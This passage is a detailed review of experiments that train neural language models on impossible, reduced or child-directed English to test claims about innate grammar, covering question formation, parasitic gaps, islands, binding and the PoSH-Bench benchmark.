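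*Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for English and Japanese altered to have subtly implausible word orders, which are possible but go against common patterns. Models learned these versions more slowly than the originals but eventually did about as well on some measures. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted by Bowers and Mitchell, the researchers warned that mistakes in constructing the altered text could explain some or all of the difference.

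### Which languages were harder

Bowers and Mitchell are less convinced by the original evidence. They write that Kallini and colleagues found two impossible languages that were harder for GPT-2 to learn than English, and several others that it learned almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that this misdescribes the study, because every altered language was harder to learn than English.

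Kallini and colleagues published these results as graphs and a written description, which says that the control was the easiest to learn in both the shuffled and marker groups and that the reversed languages were close to their control. Futrell and Mahowald are therefore right about the direction of the differences. Bowers and Mitchell are right that some differences were very small, but their count of "two" is too low, because the shuffles in wider windows were also clearly harder. Later GPT-2 figures from Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, fit this reading. Every altered language had a higher perplexity than its control, from 1.1 percent higher for full reversal to 83.9 percent higher for the random shuffle.

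Kallini and colleagues wrote that GPT-2 must have some bias that matches natural language, and suggested that this bias has to do with locality. Bowers and Mitchell, however, say that Kallini and colleagues concluded that learners need no linguistic biases.

Bowers and Mitchell make a better argument, which is that the clearly hard languages would be harder for any learner, with or without universal grammar. The random shuffle has no word order to learn. The fixed shuffles have a different order for each sentence length, so the model has to learn dozens of unrelated word orders from the amount of text it would normally have for one. On this view, the informative languages are those with a single simple rule that people supposedly can't learn, and GPT-2 learned those nearly as well as English.

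This argument does not explain away every result. Shuffling in windows of three and the even-odd shuffle each apply one simple rule to all sentences, but both were harder for GPT-2 to learn than English. Both shuffles can be undone, so the extra difficulty comes from GPT-2's bias. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull's claim of "equal facility" is therefore not true of GPT-2 in general, though it is nearly true for reversed text. Nobody has properly tested it by comparing counting rules with phrase rules.

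### Memorised forms and failed sentences

A model can predict a language well without having learned its rules. *Analyzing the Linguistic Priors of Language Models with Synthetic Languages* (Tosolini and Blevins, 2025) tested for this with languages generated from scratch. Each language divided its verbs into classes that take different endings, as Spanish does with verbs in *-ar*, *-er* and *-ir*. The languages had up to 64 classes, far more than natural languages have.

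GPT-2 learned the simpler languages faster. After 100 training sentences in a language with one class, it chose the correct form for person and number in 76.2 percent of minimal pairs. With 64 classes, it needed 10,000 sentences to do about as well. After a million sentences, it got at least 97.5 percent of pairs right in every language when the verbs had appeared in training.

The model did much worse with new verbs. In one test, it saw a new verb once in a correct form and then had to choose between an ending from the right class and one from another class. No two classes shared an ending, so a single example was enough to identify the verb's class, but models trained from scratch did no better than guessing. Tosolini and Blevins conclude that the models had mostly memorised which endings go with which verbs. This happened in languages with few classes as well as many. So a model can learn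 a simple language faster than a complicated one, as a person would, without learning the rules of either.

In *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) tested how well models recognise good sentences separately from how well they produce them. They trained GPT-2-style models on altered versions of English and tested them on BLiMP, a large set of minimal pairs covering many rules of English grammar. The models' scores fell only gradually as the languages became less natural, and the fall depended on how much information locality the alteration had destroyed. But when the models had to write their own sentences, those trained on impossible languages produced far fewer good long ones.

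One likely reason for the contrast is that a model judging a sentence is always given correct words to work from, while a model writing one has to continue from its own mistakes. Small differences in accuracy also add up over a long text. If one model chooses an acceptable next word 99 percent of the time and another 97 percent, the first has about a 67 percent chance of writing 40 words without a mistake, and the second about 30 percent.

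Janarthan and colleagues suggest that this could explain why impossible languages don't exist. If speakers could follow such a language but couldn't produce it reliably, they would fail to pass it on. In Hunter's version of the usual account in Chomsky's tradition, no child's development would ever give rise to a counting language, so there would be none for learners to pass on. An experiment with models can make failed transmission more plausible, but it can't show which account is true of people.

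### Larger models

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Jia and colleagues repeated the experiments with larger models, Llama 3.2 from Meta and Qwen2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained them on about ten million words of the same altered English and compared the perplexity on each altered language with that on its control. The table gives the increase in percent:

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
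|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Even-odd shuffle | 30.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Partial reversal | 9.9 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The penalty for counting words falls from 32.9 percent in GPT-2 to 1.2 percent in the largest Qwen model. (The perplexities printed beside the 32.9 percent figure, 24.26 and 32.14, give 32.5 percent.) Llama 3.2 3B had almost no penalty for full reversal or for counting tokens. Random shuffling still carries a substantial penalty at every model size, because a model cannot learn to predict a random order.

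Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, so they can master any language that preserves the meaning of its sentences. The researchers consider this finding closer to Chomsky's view than the results from small models.

The remaining penalty doesn't reveal what bias a large network has before it learns any language, because the larger models had already learned human languages. Before they encountered any altered English, the Llama models had trained on about 9 trillion tokens and the Qwen models on about 18 trillion. They had already learned what English words mean and which of them go together. To learn the counting language, such a model only has to learn how the verb endings have changed, while a child growing up with that language would have to learn everything else about it at the same time. Earlier training could also make altered English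 harder to learn, because the model has to overcome the patterns it learned from ordinary English.

The table also gives little reason to think that model size explains the penalty for counting words. Qwen2.5 0.5B has a sixth as many weights as Llama 3.2 3B, but its penalty is 2.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent for the Llama model. Within the Qwen family, increasing the weights from half a billion to 14 billion lowers the penalty by just one percentage point. Most of the fall comes from switching to another family of models, and the families also differ in their training text and tokenizers. Even GPT-2's figure depends on the set-up, since Kallini and colleagues found only minimal differences in perplexity among the marker languages.

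To separate the effect of size from that of earlier training, someone would have to train one large model from scratch on only an impossible language and another on only ordinary English. This would take far more computation than the experiments with GPT-2. By Jia and colleagues' estimates, training Qwen2.5-14B took about 200,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2. A useful experiment could be much smaller than that, but nobody has yet tested the claim about impossible languages on large models trained from scratch.

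### Looking for the biases that help

Kallini and Potts propose a cycle of research, because they don't expect one experiment to settle whether models can tell possible languages from impossible ones. Researchers would start with clear examples of each and train models on matched pairs. From the successes and failures, they would work out what biases the models have and state exactly how each bias might correspond to something in people. Then they would change the models' design or training to bring them closer to human learners, and test them again. Futrell and Mahowald favour this approach and say that a model can be informative even if it learns some impossible languages.

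In such a programme, a study is equally useful whether or not GPT-2 favours natural languages. Kallini and Potts also think researchers may have to give up the idea that a learner either learns a language or doesn't. Models learn by degrees, and Kallini and Potts think people do too.

Their main example of a change to the models is a weaker memory. Many current models can, in effect, recall long stretches of text perfectly, and people can't. With a weaker memory, a model might depend more on nearby words and have more trouble learning languages without information locality, as people presumably would. Reversed English probably wouldn't become any harder to learn, because reversal leaves related words as close together as before. If children really can't learn a reversed language, some other bias must be responsible.

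## Models trained on limited or ambiguous input

A child learning English hears few of the sentences that would settle which rules the language follows. Researchers reproduce this shortage by training networks from scratch, either on artificial text with all such sentences removed or on about as much English as a child hears.

### Questions without the deciding examples

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, used a miniature English of 75 words. Their networks read a statement followed by an instruction, then either repeated the statement or turned it into a question. The networks practised both tasks on the first two kinds of statement below, but only repetition on the third:

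| Statement | Repeat it | Turn it into a question |
|---|---|---|
| The newts do see my yak | In training | In training |
| The newts do see my yak who does fly | In training | In training |
| The newts who don't fly do see my yak | In training | Only in the test |

In the first two kinds of sentence, the first auxiliary is also the auxiliary of the main clause, so the linear and hierarchical rules give the same question. In the third, the hierarchical rule gives "Do the newts who don't fly see my yak?" and the linear rule gives "Don't the newts who fly do see my yak?" The researchers scored only the first word of the answer, because most networks garbled the rest.

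The researchers tested nine kinds of recurrent network and trained 100 copies of each. One kind failed even on ordinary examples. Of the other eight, six leaned towards the linear rule, and four of these put the correct auxiliary first in at most 5 percent of cases. The other two leaned towards the hierarchical rule, with typical scores of 64 and 78 percent. Copies of one network that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their examples scored from 17 to 90 percent.

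A second task showed that the two exceptions had no general preference for hierarchy. The networks had to put "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The verb should agree with its subject, *zebra*, giving *swims*, but a network that follows the nearest noun writes *swim*. All the ordinary networks that had learned the task followed the nearest noun almost every time.

Only one design chose the hierarchical rule in both tasks, scoring 99 and 94 percent. Its connections followed the correct phrase structure, which the researchers supplied for each sentence. Supplying the wrong structure did not work, and neither did marking the phrases with brackets in the text. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a learner may need syntactic structure built into its design, at least if it learns from text alone.

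### Why the training objective matters

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained transformers on the same question data and got a different result by changing what the models were trained to predict (the training objective). McCoy and colleagues had trained their networks to predict only the output, which for "The newts do see my yak" and its question is seven tokens, counting the question mark. A language model must also predict the statement and the instruction, which makes 15 tokens in all.

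Transformers trained to predict the whole sequence chose the right auxiliary in about 75 percent of the withheld questions, averaged over five runs, and some runs reached 100 percent. Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, including German questions and passives, and only whole-sequence prediction did well on all five. A recurrent network, which is an older design, also learned the hierarchical rule for questions when they trained it to predict the whole sequence, but not when they trained it to predict only the output, so the transformer's newer design was not the reason for the result.

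A network that only has to produce the question can succeed in training by moving the first auxiliary to the front. A network that predicts every word also has to predict statements like "The newts who don't fly do see my yak". The second auxiliary there is *do* rather than *does* because the subject is *newts*, however many words come between them. The linear rule is simpler for questions alone, but a grammar with phrases may be the simpler description of the whole text, as Perfors and colleagues had argued for speech to children.

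Ahuja and colleagues tested this explanation by applying Perfors and colleagues' grammar-comparison method to a simplified agreement task. Transformers generalised hierarchically on a dataset that a grammar with phrases explained best, but not on one that a word-by-word grammar explained better. This supports the explanation, but it is a correlation in one small task.

The networks learned both rules rather than switching from one to the other. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained model that got 30 percent of the withheld questions right and disabled some of its attention components. Depending on which they disabled, the rest of the model followed either the hierarchical rule or the linear rule perfectly. Both parts were still there late in training. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that distinguished the two rules to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a part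 that followed the linear rule, so direct evidence had removed a rule that indirect evidence had only outweighed.

Futrell and Mahowald cite the contrast between these experiments as a reason not to judge language models by the failures of earlier networks. That is fair, but the network's success depended on its starting weights, while children all end up with the same rule. The network was also trained to form questions in a way no child is. Half of its training examples, 50,000 of them, paired a statement with its question, and the network went through them 24 times.

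### Real speech to children

In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues trained ten transformers and ten recurrent networks to predict the text of 9.6 million words of transcribed speech from adults to children in North America. Both kinds of network predicted it better than a program that uses only the last few words, and both passed most tests of grammatical rules.

For the question rule, the researchers gave the networks six candidates for each statement. The statement "The dog who has seen a boy did try", for instance, yields these three, among others:

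- "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", which is correct
- "Has the dog who seen a boy did try?", which follows the linear rule
- "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which fronts the first auxiliary but drops the second

The networks chose the third type most often and the correct type second least often. Another candidate, "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?", is wrong but puts the right auxiliary at the front. Together with the correct question, it accounted for 26 percent of the recurrent networks' choices and 27 percent of the transformers'. Random choice would give 33 percent.

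Yedetore and colleagues then trained networks directly on turning statements into questions, using about 11,000 pairs based on real questions to children. Some had first learned to predict the transcripts. None of the networks learned the hierarchical rule. Their output depended on word order and on the particular words in the sentence.

So a network trained to predict text learns the hierarchical rule only if the text contains the right cues. Sentences addressed to children average only five words, which leaves little room for one clause inside another. The researchers conclude that children either have stronger biases than these networks or use information that transcripts leave out, such as intonation and what is happening around them.

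Starting with simple speech may still help models learn grammar. Mueller and Linzen (2023) found that models formed hierarchical rules more readily if their training began with speech addressed to children, as summarised in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024).

### Gaps that depend on other gaps

In "I know who you talked with yesterday", *who* belongs after *with*, where nothing is pronounced. Linguists call the moved word a filler and the empty place a gap. A filler needs a gap, so "I know who you talked with Mary yesterday" is ungrammatical because *Mary* occupies the place where the gap should be. Some parts of a sentence, called islands, normally cannot contain a gap even when there is a filler.

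Wilcox, Futrell and Levy argued in 2024 that networks can learn filler-gap dependencies and island constraints without any built-in knowledge specific to language. Their models included a recurrent network trained on Wikipedia, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The models assigned a higher probability to a gap after a filler, and this effect was weaker inside an island. The researchers concluded that the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument fails for this part of grammar.

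Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, replied that the test was too easy. They used two constructions in which a second gap makes an otherwise impossible one acceptable:

| Construction | Ungrammatical: one gap | Grammatical: two gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gap | I know who John's talking to __ is going to annoy you soon | I know who John's talking to __ is going to annoy __ soon |
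| Across-the-board movement | I know who John met __ recently and is going to annoy you soon | I know who John met __ recently and is going to annoy __ soon |

The good sentence in the first row means that John's talking to someone will annoy that person. The gap after *talking to* is inside the subject, which is an island, and is allowed only because there is another gap after *annoy*. In the second row, *and* joins two parts of the sentence, and a filler cannot come from just one of them. The two sentences in each row are identical up to *annoy*, so the researchers could compare the probabilities of *you* and *soon* as the next word.

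Researchers made thousands of sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and tested seven models on them. GPT-3 preferred the grammatical sentence in 41 percent of the parasitic-gap pairs and 72 percent of the across-the-board pairs. No other model got above 18 percent on the first or 30 percent on the second. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the other six models tended to prefer the ungrammatical sentence in both kinds of pair, and GPT-3 did so in the parasitic-gap pairs.

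They might have done so simply because *annoy you* is a common phrase. Lan and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which Wilcox and colleagues had also used. It tests only whether a model favors the gap more in a sentence with a filler than in a matching sentence without one. Nearly all scores rose, but only GPT-3 and GPT-J, an open model of similar design, did convincingly well. The researchers estimate that GPT-3 trained on as many words as a person would hear in 10,000 years.

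Either the network or the corpus could cause a failure like this. To find out which, the researchers retrained a transformer on the same 90 million tokens of Wikipedia with 200 sentences added. These included simpler examples of the two constructions than those in the test, and matching sentences with no filler or gap.

| Measure | Parasitic gaps, before → after | Across-the-board, before → after |
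|---|---|---|
| Prefers the grammatical sentence | 1.3% → 5.3% | 13.7% → 35.8% |
| Filler raises the expectation of a gap | 14.4% → 65.5% | 56.7% → 97.2% |

The network could evidently use such examples, so Lan and colleagues tentatively infer that ordinary text contains too few of them. The experiment also suggests that the shortage is small, since 200 sentences are a tiny fraction of 90 million tokens. Both inferences call for caution because the researchers did only one training run, the added sentences came from templates much like those used in the test, and the model still preferred the wrong parasitic-gap sentence 19 times out of 20.

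### The replies

In a follow-up study, Ziv and colleagues, who included the same three researchers, tested eight models on new versions of the sentences. Two of the models came from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train models on 10 or 100 million words of text suited to children. Seven of the eight models preferred the ungrammatical sentence in most cases. The exception was a Llama model trained on about 9 trillion tokens.

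They also tested a rule about the word *that*. English speakers accept "Who did you say loves Sue?" but not "Who did you say that loves Sue?" The same *that* is harmless when *who* is the object, as in "Who did you say that Sue loves?" Ziv and colleagues quote counts by the linguist Colin Phillips from 11,308 utterances to children:

| | Without *that* | With *that* |
|---|---|---|
| *Who* as object | 159 | 2 |
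| *Who* as subject | 13 | 0 |

A child who never hears the bad type can conclude very little from its absence, because the good type with *that* is almost as rare. Even if *that* were as common with subjects as with objects, one would expect to find none in thirteen or so subject questions. Again only the Llama model did well. The comparison is rough because it sets the probability of *loves* after "Who did you say that" against the probability of *Sue*, so it partly measures how common those words are.

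*Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4, a very large model, judges parasitic gaps in English almost perfectly. This shows that networks can learn the pattern from enough text, but not whether they could learn it from as much language as a child gets. Recent versions of ChatGPT also seem to follow the rule about *that*, though Ziv and colleagues think their training data may include linguists' papers on it.

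Nobody seems to have published a point-by-point answer to Lan and colleagues. Futrell, whose work they criticised, and Mahowald describe their paper as part of a cumulative series of studies, in which early results lead to challenges and then to better methods. Lan and colleagues' argument also depends on when people learn these constructions. Most experiments with children concern ordinary questions and relative clauses, which have a single gap.

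### Taking a construction out of the corpus

Removing sentences from a corpus tests learning from indirect evidence more cleanly than adding them, because the researcher knows that the construction is absent from the training data. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed sentences containing phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because *a* normally goes with a singular noun and the number usually comes before the adjective. The researchers found 2,448 examples in the BabyLM corpus, about one in every 4,700 utterances.

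The researchers trained small transformers on the corpus with and without sentences containing phrases like "a beautiful five days", then tested them on new phrases of the same kind. A model passed an item only if it scored the correct phrase higher than all four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Random guessing would pass 6 percent of items.

| Training corpus | Score on phrases like "a beautiful five days" |
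|---|---|
| With the 2,448 examples | About 70% |
| With the examples removed | 47% |
| With each example changed to the order "five beautiful a days" | About 43% |

A model can learn much of the pattern in "a beautiful five days" without any direct examples. Models trained on the made-up order "five beautiful a days" scored only 37 percent when tested on it, lower than other models scored on the real construction without having seen it in training. The rest of English evidently helps models learn the real order but not the made-up one.

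The researchers looked for the source of this support by removing related sentences too. When they removed phrases like "a few days is all we need", which also treat several days as a single amount, the models assigned the unseen construction a lower probability. Removing the same amount of unrelated text had little effect. In another experiment, which included direct examples of the construction, the models learned more from examples with varied adjectives, numbers and nouns than from a few phrases repeated many times, as people do in other learning tasks.

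This is good evidence that learners can use common constructions to learn rare ones. Misra and Mahowald point out that Chomsky's followers could accept this conclusion, since they also derive rare constructions from more basic ones. But such transfer doesn't always happen. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, describe an experiment in which Howitt and colleagues gave recurrent networks extra examples of one construction with fillers and gaps. The networks got no better at other constructions of this kind.

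### Four standard cases in one test

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, introduced PoSH-Bench to test several of the standard cases under the same conditions. Its name stands for the Poverty of the Stimulus Hypothesis. It has 4,500 minimal pairs of nine types, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
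|---|---|---|
| Questions | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself | The boy said the girl likes himself |
| *Wanna* | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

Binding is the rule that a word like *herself* must refer to someone in its own clause. The *wanna* rule is that speakers don't merge *want* and *to* when there is a gap between them. In "Who do you want to laugh?", *who* is the one laughing, so it leaves a gap between *want* and *to*.

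Yang and colleagues used training texts of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. The first three sizes span common estimates of how much a child hears by age five. About three-quarters of the text in those three is transcribed speech, including conversations and television a child might overhear, and the rest is simple writing. For each of these three sizes, the team made one version with no direct examples of the four rules and another with direct examples at their natural rate. They trained GPT-2-style transformers, recurrent networks and a program that looks at only five words at a time.

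The table gives the transformers' scores in percent, averaged over three runs. In the first three columns, the first number is for text without direct examples and the second is for text with them. The 100-million-word text includes direct examples. Guessing would score 50%.

| Group | 10 million | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 / 67.9 | 72.0 / 78.9 | 72.2 / 76.2 | 81.5 | Clauses like "after seeing": 67% at age 3, 78% at 4. Relative clauses: 55% at 3–4, 93% at 4–5 |
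| Questions | 55.7 / 55.0 | 54.7 / 53.3 | 53.8 / 54.1 | 51.9 | 38% from 3 years 2 months to 4 years 7 months, then 80% up to 5 years 11 months |
| Binding | 52.8 / 53.4 | 57.6 / 57.3 | 65.1 / 62.1 | 73.1 | 58% at 4 to 4½, 89% at 6 to 6½ |
| *Wanna* | 77.7 / 64.9 | 70.1 / 61.5 | 84.9 / 75.2 | 92.1 | Judge as adults do by 3 years 11 months |

The children's figures come from older experiments in which they produced sentences or acted them out, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the models'. The younger children weren't choosing between two sentences, so their 38 percent on questions isn't below chance. The trends are easier to compare. On binding, children go from just over half right to almost 90 percent in about two years, while the transformers reach only 73 percent with 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 12.

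Trained on 10 million words with no direct examples, the transformers scored above chance in all four groups. Yang and colleagues take this as a challenge to the view that the input is too poor to learn from. However, the five-word program, which cannot represent phrases inside phrases, scored 61 percent on questions from the same 10 million words, more than the transformers, and 77 percent on *wanna*, about the same as they did. A score above chance in those two groups is therefore not evidence of a hierarchical rule. The evidence is stronger for islands, where the program scored 58 percent, and for binding, where it stayed below 50 percent at every size while the transformers improved.

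The transformers did worst on questions, the most famous case. More text did not help, and at 100 million words their scores were indistinguishable from chance. They had particular trouble with relative clauses that have their own subject, as in "Will the man who the boy did see leave?", which children also learn late. Other networks did better. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79 percent on questions, and GPT-5.4 scored over 90 percent on all nine types.

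Keeping the direct examples made little consistent difference. For *wanna*, the transformers did better without them. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing so many other questions made those with *wanna* stand out more. The models needed only indirect evidence to learn most of what they did learn about islands and binding.

The kind of text mattered more. Transformers trained on Wikipedia did badly on *wanna*, which rarely occurs there. Yang and colleagues write that the child-like text also gave better results on questions, but in their table the Wikipedia models scored higher at every size, at 59 to 61 percent. Wikipedia's longer sentences may contain more of the relevant clauses.

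### Adding a bias

If ordinary networks learn too slowly, one with a more suitable bias might keep up with children. Yang and colleagues tried three additions, using 10 million words without direct examples:

- **Practice with brackets.** Before any English, the model trained briefly on an invented language of brackets, in which every opening bracket must eventually be closed. This might prepare it for clauses inside clauses.
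- **Sentence structure.** A parser worked out which words in each sentence depend on which, and training pushed the model's attention to follow those links.
- **A short memory that grows.** At first the model strongly favoured nearby words. This preference shrank to 60 percent of its strength with each pass through the text, so that by the tenth pass only about 1 percent remained. The idea comes from a theory that children learn grammar well *because* they can hold so little in memory.

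On three broad tests of English grammar, the model with sentence structure did best and the one with a growing memory came second. On PoSH-Bench the gains were smaller and less consistent. Sentence structure helped with questions and binding but not with islands, where performance improved when the researchers combined sentence structure with the growing memory. No addition helped everywhere, but the researchers tried only one way of building in each bias, with a single set of training settings, so another version might do better.

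McCoy and Griffiths gave a network a bias in a more general way in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). A Bayesian learner like those of Horning or of Yang and Piantadosi can find a rule from a few examples but is too slow for millions of words of real speech, while an ordinary network can handle the speech but needs many examples. McCoy and Griffiths started from a Bayesian prior, which makes some formal languages more probable than others, and drew many small invented languages from it. They trained the network on these languages one after another, adjusting its starting weights so that it would learn the next one faster.

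The network could then learn new formal languages from few examples, much as the Bayesian learner does, and parts of English syntax from ordinary sentences. Its earlier training included no English, but that training wasn't neutral, because the researchers' choice of prior determined which languages it included. With this method, researchers can state a bias exactly, put it into a network and measure its effect.

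### When the knowledge appears

A model that passes a test at the end of its training may have learned the rule far later than a child would. Desai and Nair followed a BabyLM model from 1 million to 100 million training tokens to find out when it began to connect fillers with gaps. Like Kallini and colleagues in their work on marker languages, they changed the model's internal activity rather than only comparing probabilities.

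The researchers ran the model on a sentence with a filler, such as "what" in "What did the student read", where a question mark should come next. They also ran it on a similar sentence without a filler, where an object such as *him* should come next. They then copied one component of the model's activity on the first sentence into its activity on the second and measured how far its prediction moved from *him* towards the question mark. On their scale, 0 means no effect and anything above 8 means a strong effect.

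The effect was about 0.8 after 1 million tokens and 3 after 10 million. It became strong only after about 50 million, and reached 10.6 for questions by the end of training. Children show some sensitivity to fillers and gaps at 18 months and know a good deal about them between three and five. Desai and Nair conclude that human learners need language-specific biases as well as statistical learning. The model does learn more slowly than a child, but children's speed could also come from a bias that isn't specific to language, or from the sights and sounds the model lacked.

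The model had partly connected different constructions. Desai and Nair also used sentences like "The author, the teacher liked", which children almost never hear. A component learned from these sentences had an effect of 7.8 on questions, and one learned from questions had an effect of 6.2 on these sentences. Both effects are smaller than those within a single construction, which were about 10. Desai and Nair had expected questions, the more common construction, to help the rare one more than the reverse, and they could only guess why that didn't happen.

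Chang and colleagues (2025) also studied BabyLM models and found only partial knowledge of islands. Models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed on islands formed by clauses beginning with words like *whether* and by clauses like "after seeing Jack". In PoSH-Bench, transformers trained on similar amounts of text did better on these two types than on islands with relative clauses. Yang and colleagues note that the 2025 study used a stricter test.

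## What each kind of result could show about innate grammar

Results from language models support conclusions about children only when combined with assumptions about what the model started with, what it learned from and how closely it resembles a child. Researchers who disagree about innate grammar often accept the same results but differ over these assumptions, or over what they mean by "innate".

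### Three claims about what children bring

The claim that grammar is innate can mean any of three things. The first is that children need some inductive bias to learn a language. The second is that part of this bias is specific to language. The third is that the bias makes some grammars impossible for any child to acquire as a first language, however much of the language the child hears.

The first claim is true of every learner, so no experiment could refute it. The second and third often appear together, but either could be true without the other. A child might be born with a language-specific preference for rules about phrases, but give it up after hearing enough sentences that go against it. Conversely, the limits of human memory, which affect far more than language, might make some grammars impossible to learn.

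A soft bias against a grammar gives it a low starting probability, while a hard limit gives it a starting probability of zero. A learner with a soft bias can still come to favour the grammar after enough sentences, as in the example of the tight and loose grammars. With a hard limit, no number of sentences will help, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, since a soft bias that took two hundred years of speech to overcome would look just like a hard limit.

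*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two claims about the evidence available to a learner. The stronger claim is that no amount of exposure to a language would be enough to learn its syntax, and the weaker is that what children actually hear is not enough. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument needs only the weaker claim, but linguists have made the stronger one too. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2015 article, co-written by Chomsky, which argued that statistical methods could not tell ungrammatical questions like "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" from good ones without built-in formal structure. Models trained on trillions of words have made such claims very hard to defend, but they are not evidence against the weaker claim, because no child hears that many words.

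### What a pretrained model brings to an invented language

The simplest argument from invented languages against innate grammar runs as follows:

1. A language model worked out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a page or two of examples.
2. Nobody built any grammar into the model.

   *So a learner can work out a grammar from a few examples without built-in grammar.*

   *So children don't need innate grammar.*

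Both premises are true of the best models at the linguistics olympiad, but the first conclusion doesn't follow. Nobody built grammar into these models before pretraining, but they had already learned a great deal of it from text in many human languages by the time they were given the olympiad problems.

*A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling* (2025) points out that no linguist of Chomsky's school would confuse an adult's grammar with the "language acquisition device", their name for whatever lets a child acquire that grammar. In a language model, the network's design and training procedure are the closest equivalent of the device, and the trained weights correspond to the adult's grammar. A prompt in an invented language tests the trained weights.

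A pretrained model that encounters Camlang is therefore like an adult learning a second language. If an English speaker learns Esperanto in a few months, that isn't evidence for or against innate grammar, because her expectations about nouns, verbs and clauses may come from English, her genes or both. A supporter of innate grammar can accept all of the model's results and might even count them as support, since the model learns the new language quickly only because it already encodes much of what human languages have in common.

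*Not-so-strange love* (McCoy, 2026), a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, describes an earlier experiment that shows how much such preparation can help. McCoy and colleagues trained a network on many small languages whose syllables all followed one theory from Chomsky's tradition. The network could then learn the syllable patterns of a new language from 100 examples, while standard networks needed 20,000. McCoy describes this training as giving a network a version of universal grammar. Pretraining on the web is much less tidy, but it may have a similar effect.

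The comparison with adults isn't perfect. People become worse at learning the grammar of a new language after puberty. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues tested whether models decline too, in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024). Late in training, the models were still much better able to learn than people are after puberty. The researchers take this as strong evidence against the idea that learning a first language must by itself cause the decline, but as only weak evidence that an innate mechanism causes it. The objection to pretrained models still holds despite this difference, because it depends only on what the model already knows.

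A pretrained model's failure gives us just as little evidence about children. When GPT-5 misread Camlang or did worse than a simple program on random automata, the cause could have been how its tokenizer splits unfamiliar words, the length of the prompt, or patterns it had learned from human languages that didn't fit the new one.

The same doubt applies when models fail on real languages. *Linguistics should not stop worrying about languages other than English* (Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson, 2026) describes a common agreement pattern in Icelandic that children master after hearing at most 20 million words. Native speakers accepted 99 percent of the grammatical sentences and almost none of the ungrammatical ones. The best of the 2024 models judged 57 percent of the sentences correctly, and almost all the others did worse than guessing. But such models learn mostly from English, so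 Icelandic may be something like a second language for them too.

A result is evidence about whether children have an innate grammar only if it would be more likely on one view than on the other. Chomsky and his opponents can both expect a model trained on much of the web to do well on some new languages and poorly on others, so mixed results alone would not favor either view.

### Following rules and acquiring a grammar

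A model that works from a grammar book may not be acquiring a grammar. A linguist can state the rules of a language she doesn't speak. Speakers also follow many rules they can't state, such as the German rule that a "d" at the end of a word is pronounced "t".

This difference is central to a dispute about the made-up word *glart*. In *Fundamental principles of linguistic structure are not represented by ChatGPT* (2025), Murphy, Leivada and colleagues told models that *glart* means a group of aliens and can also refer to the action of pleasing, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical.

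Answering the question requires parsing a sentence like "Aliens aliens please please aliens", which is confusing but grammatical. It means that aliens who are pleased by other aliens also please aliens. Using the new word as both noun and verb gives "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts". The sentence in the prompt has *glarts* in fourth place, where a plural subject requires *glart*, so it is ungrammatical on this reading. Reaching that conclusion takes deliberate analysis and assumes that the new verb works like *please*.

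Futrell and Mahowald reply that even they, as professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer. The prompt leaves open whether *glart* can be a verb with an object, and whether its subject is the one who pleases or feels pleased. They tried the question on newer models, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer that Murphy and colleagues intended, with the caveat that it might change if the verb's subject and object were reversed, as with *like*. Futrell and Mahowald find such questions interesting but don't accept them as a test of whether a model has learned grammar, because many people would fail them and a model may use a different mechanism to answer questions about language than to produce ordinary text.

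*Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2026) gives the example of a five-year-old who speaks very well but can't draw the structure of a sentence or explain what makes one ungrammatical. It also reports that models that have only been pretrained seem unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical, although the probabilities they assign do reflect grammaticality. They gain this ability after a little fine-tuning, even on data that contain no such questions.

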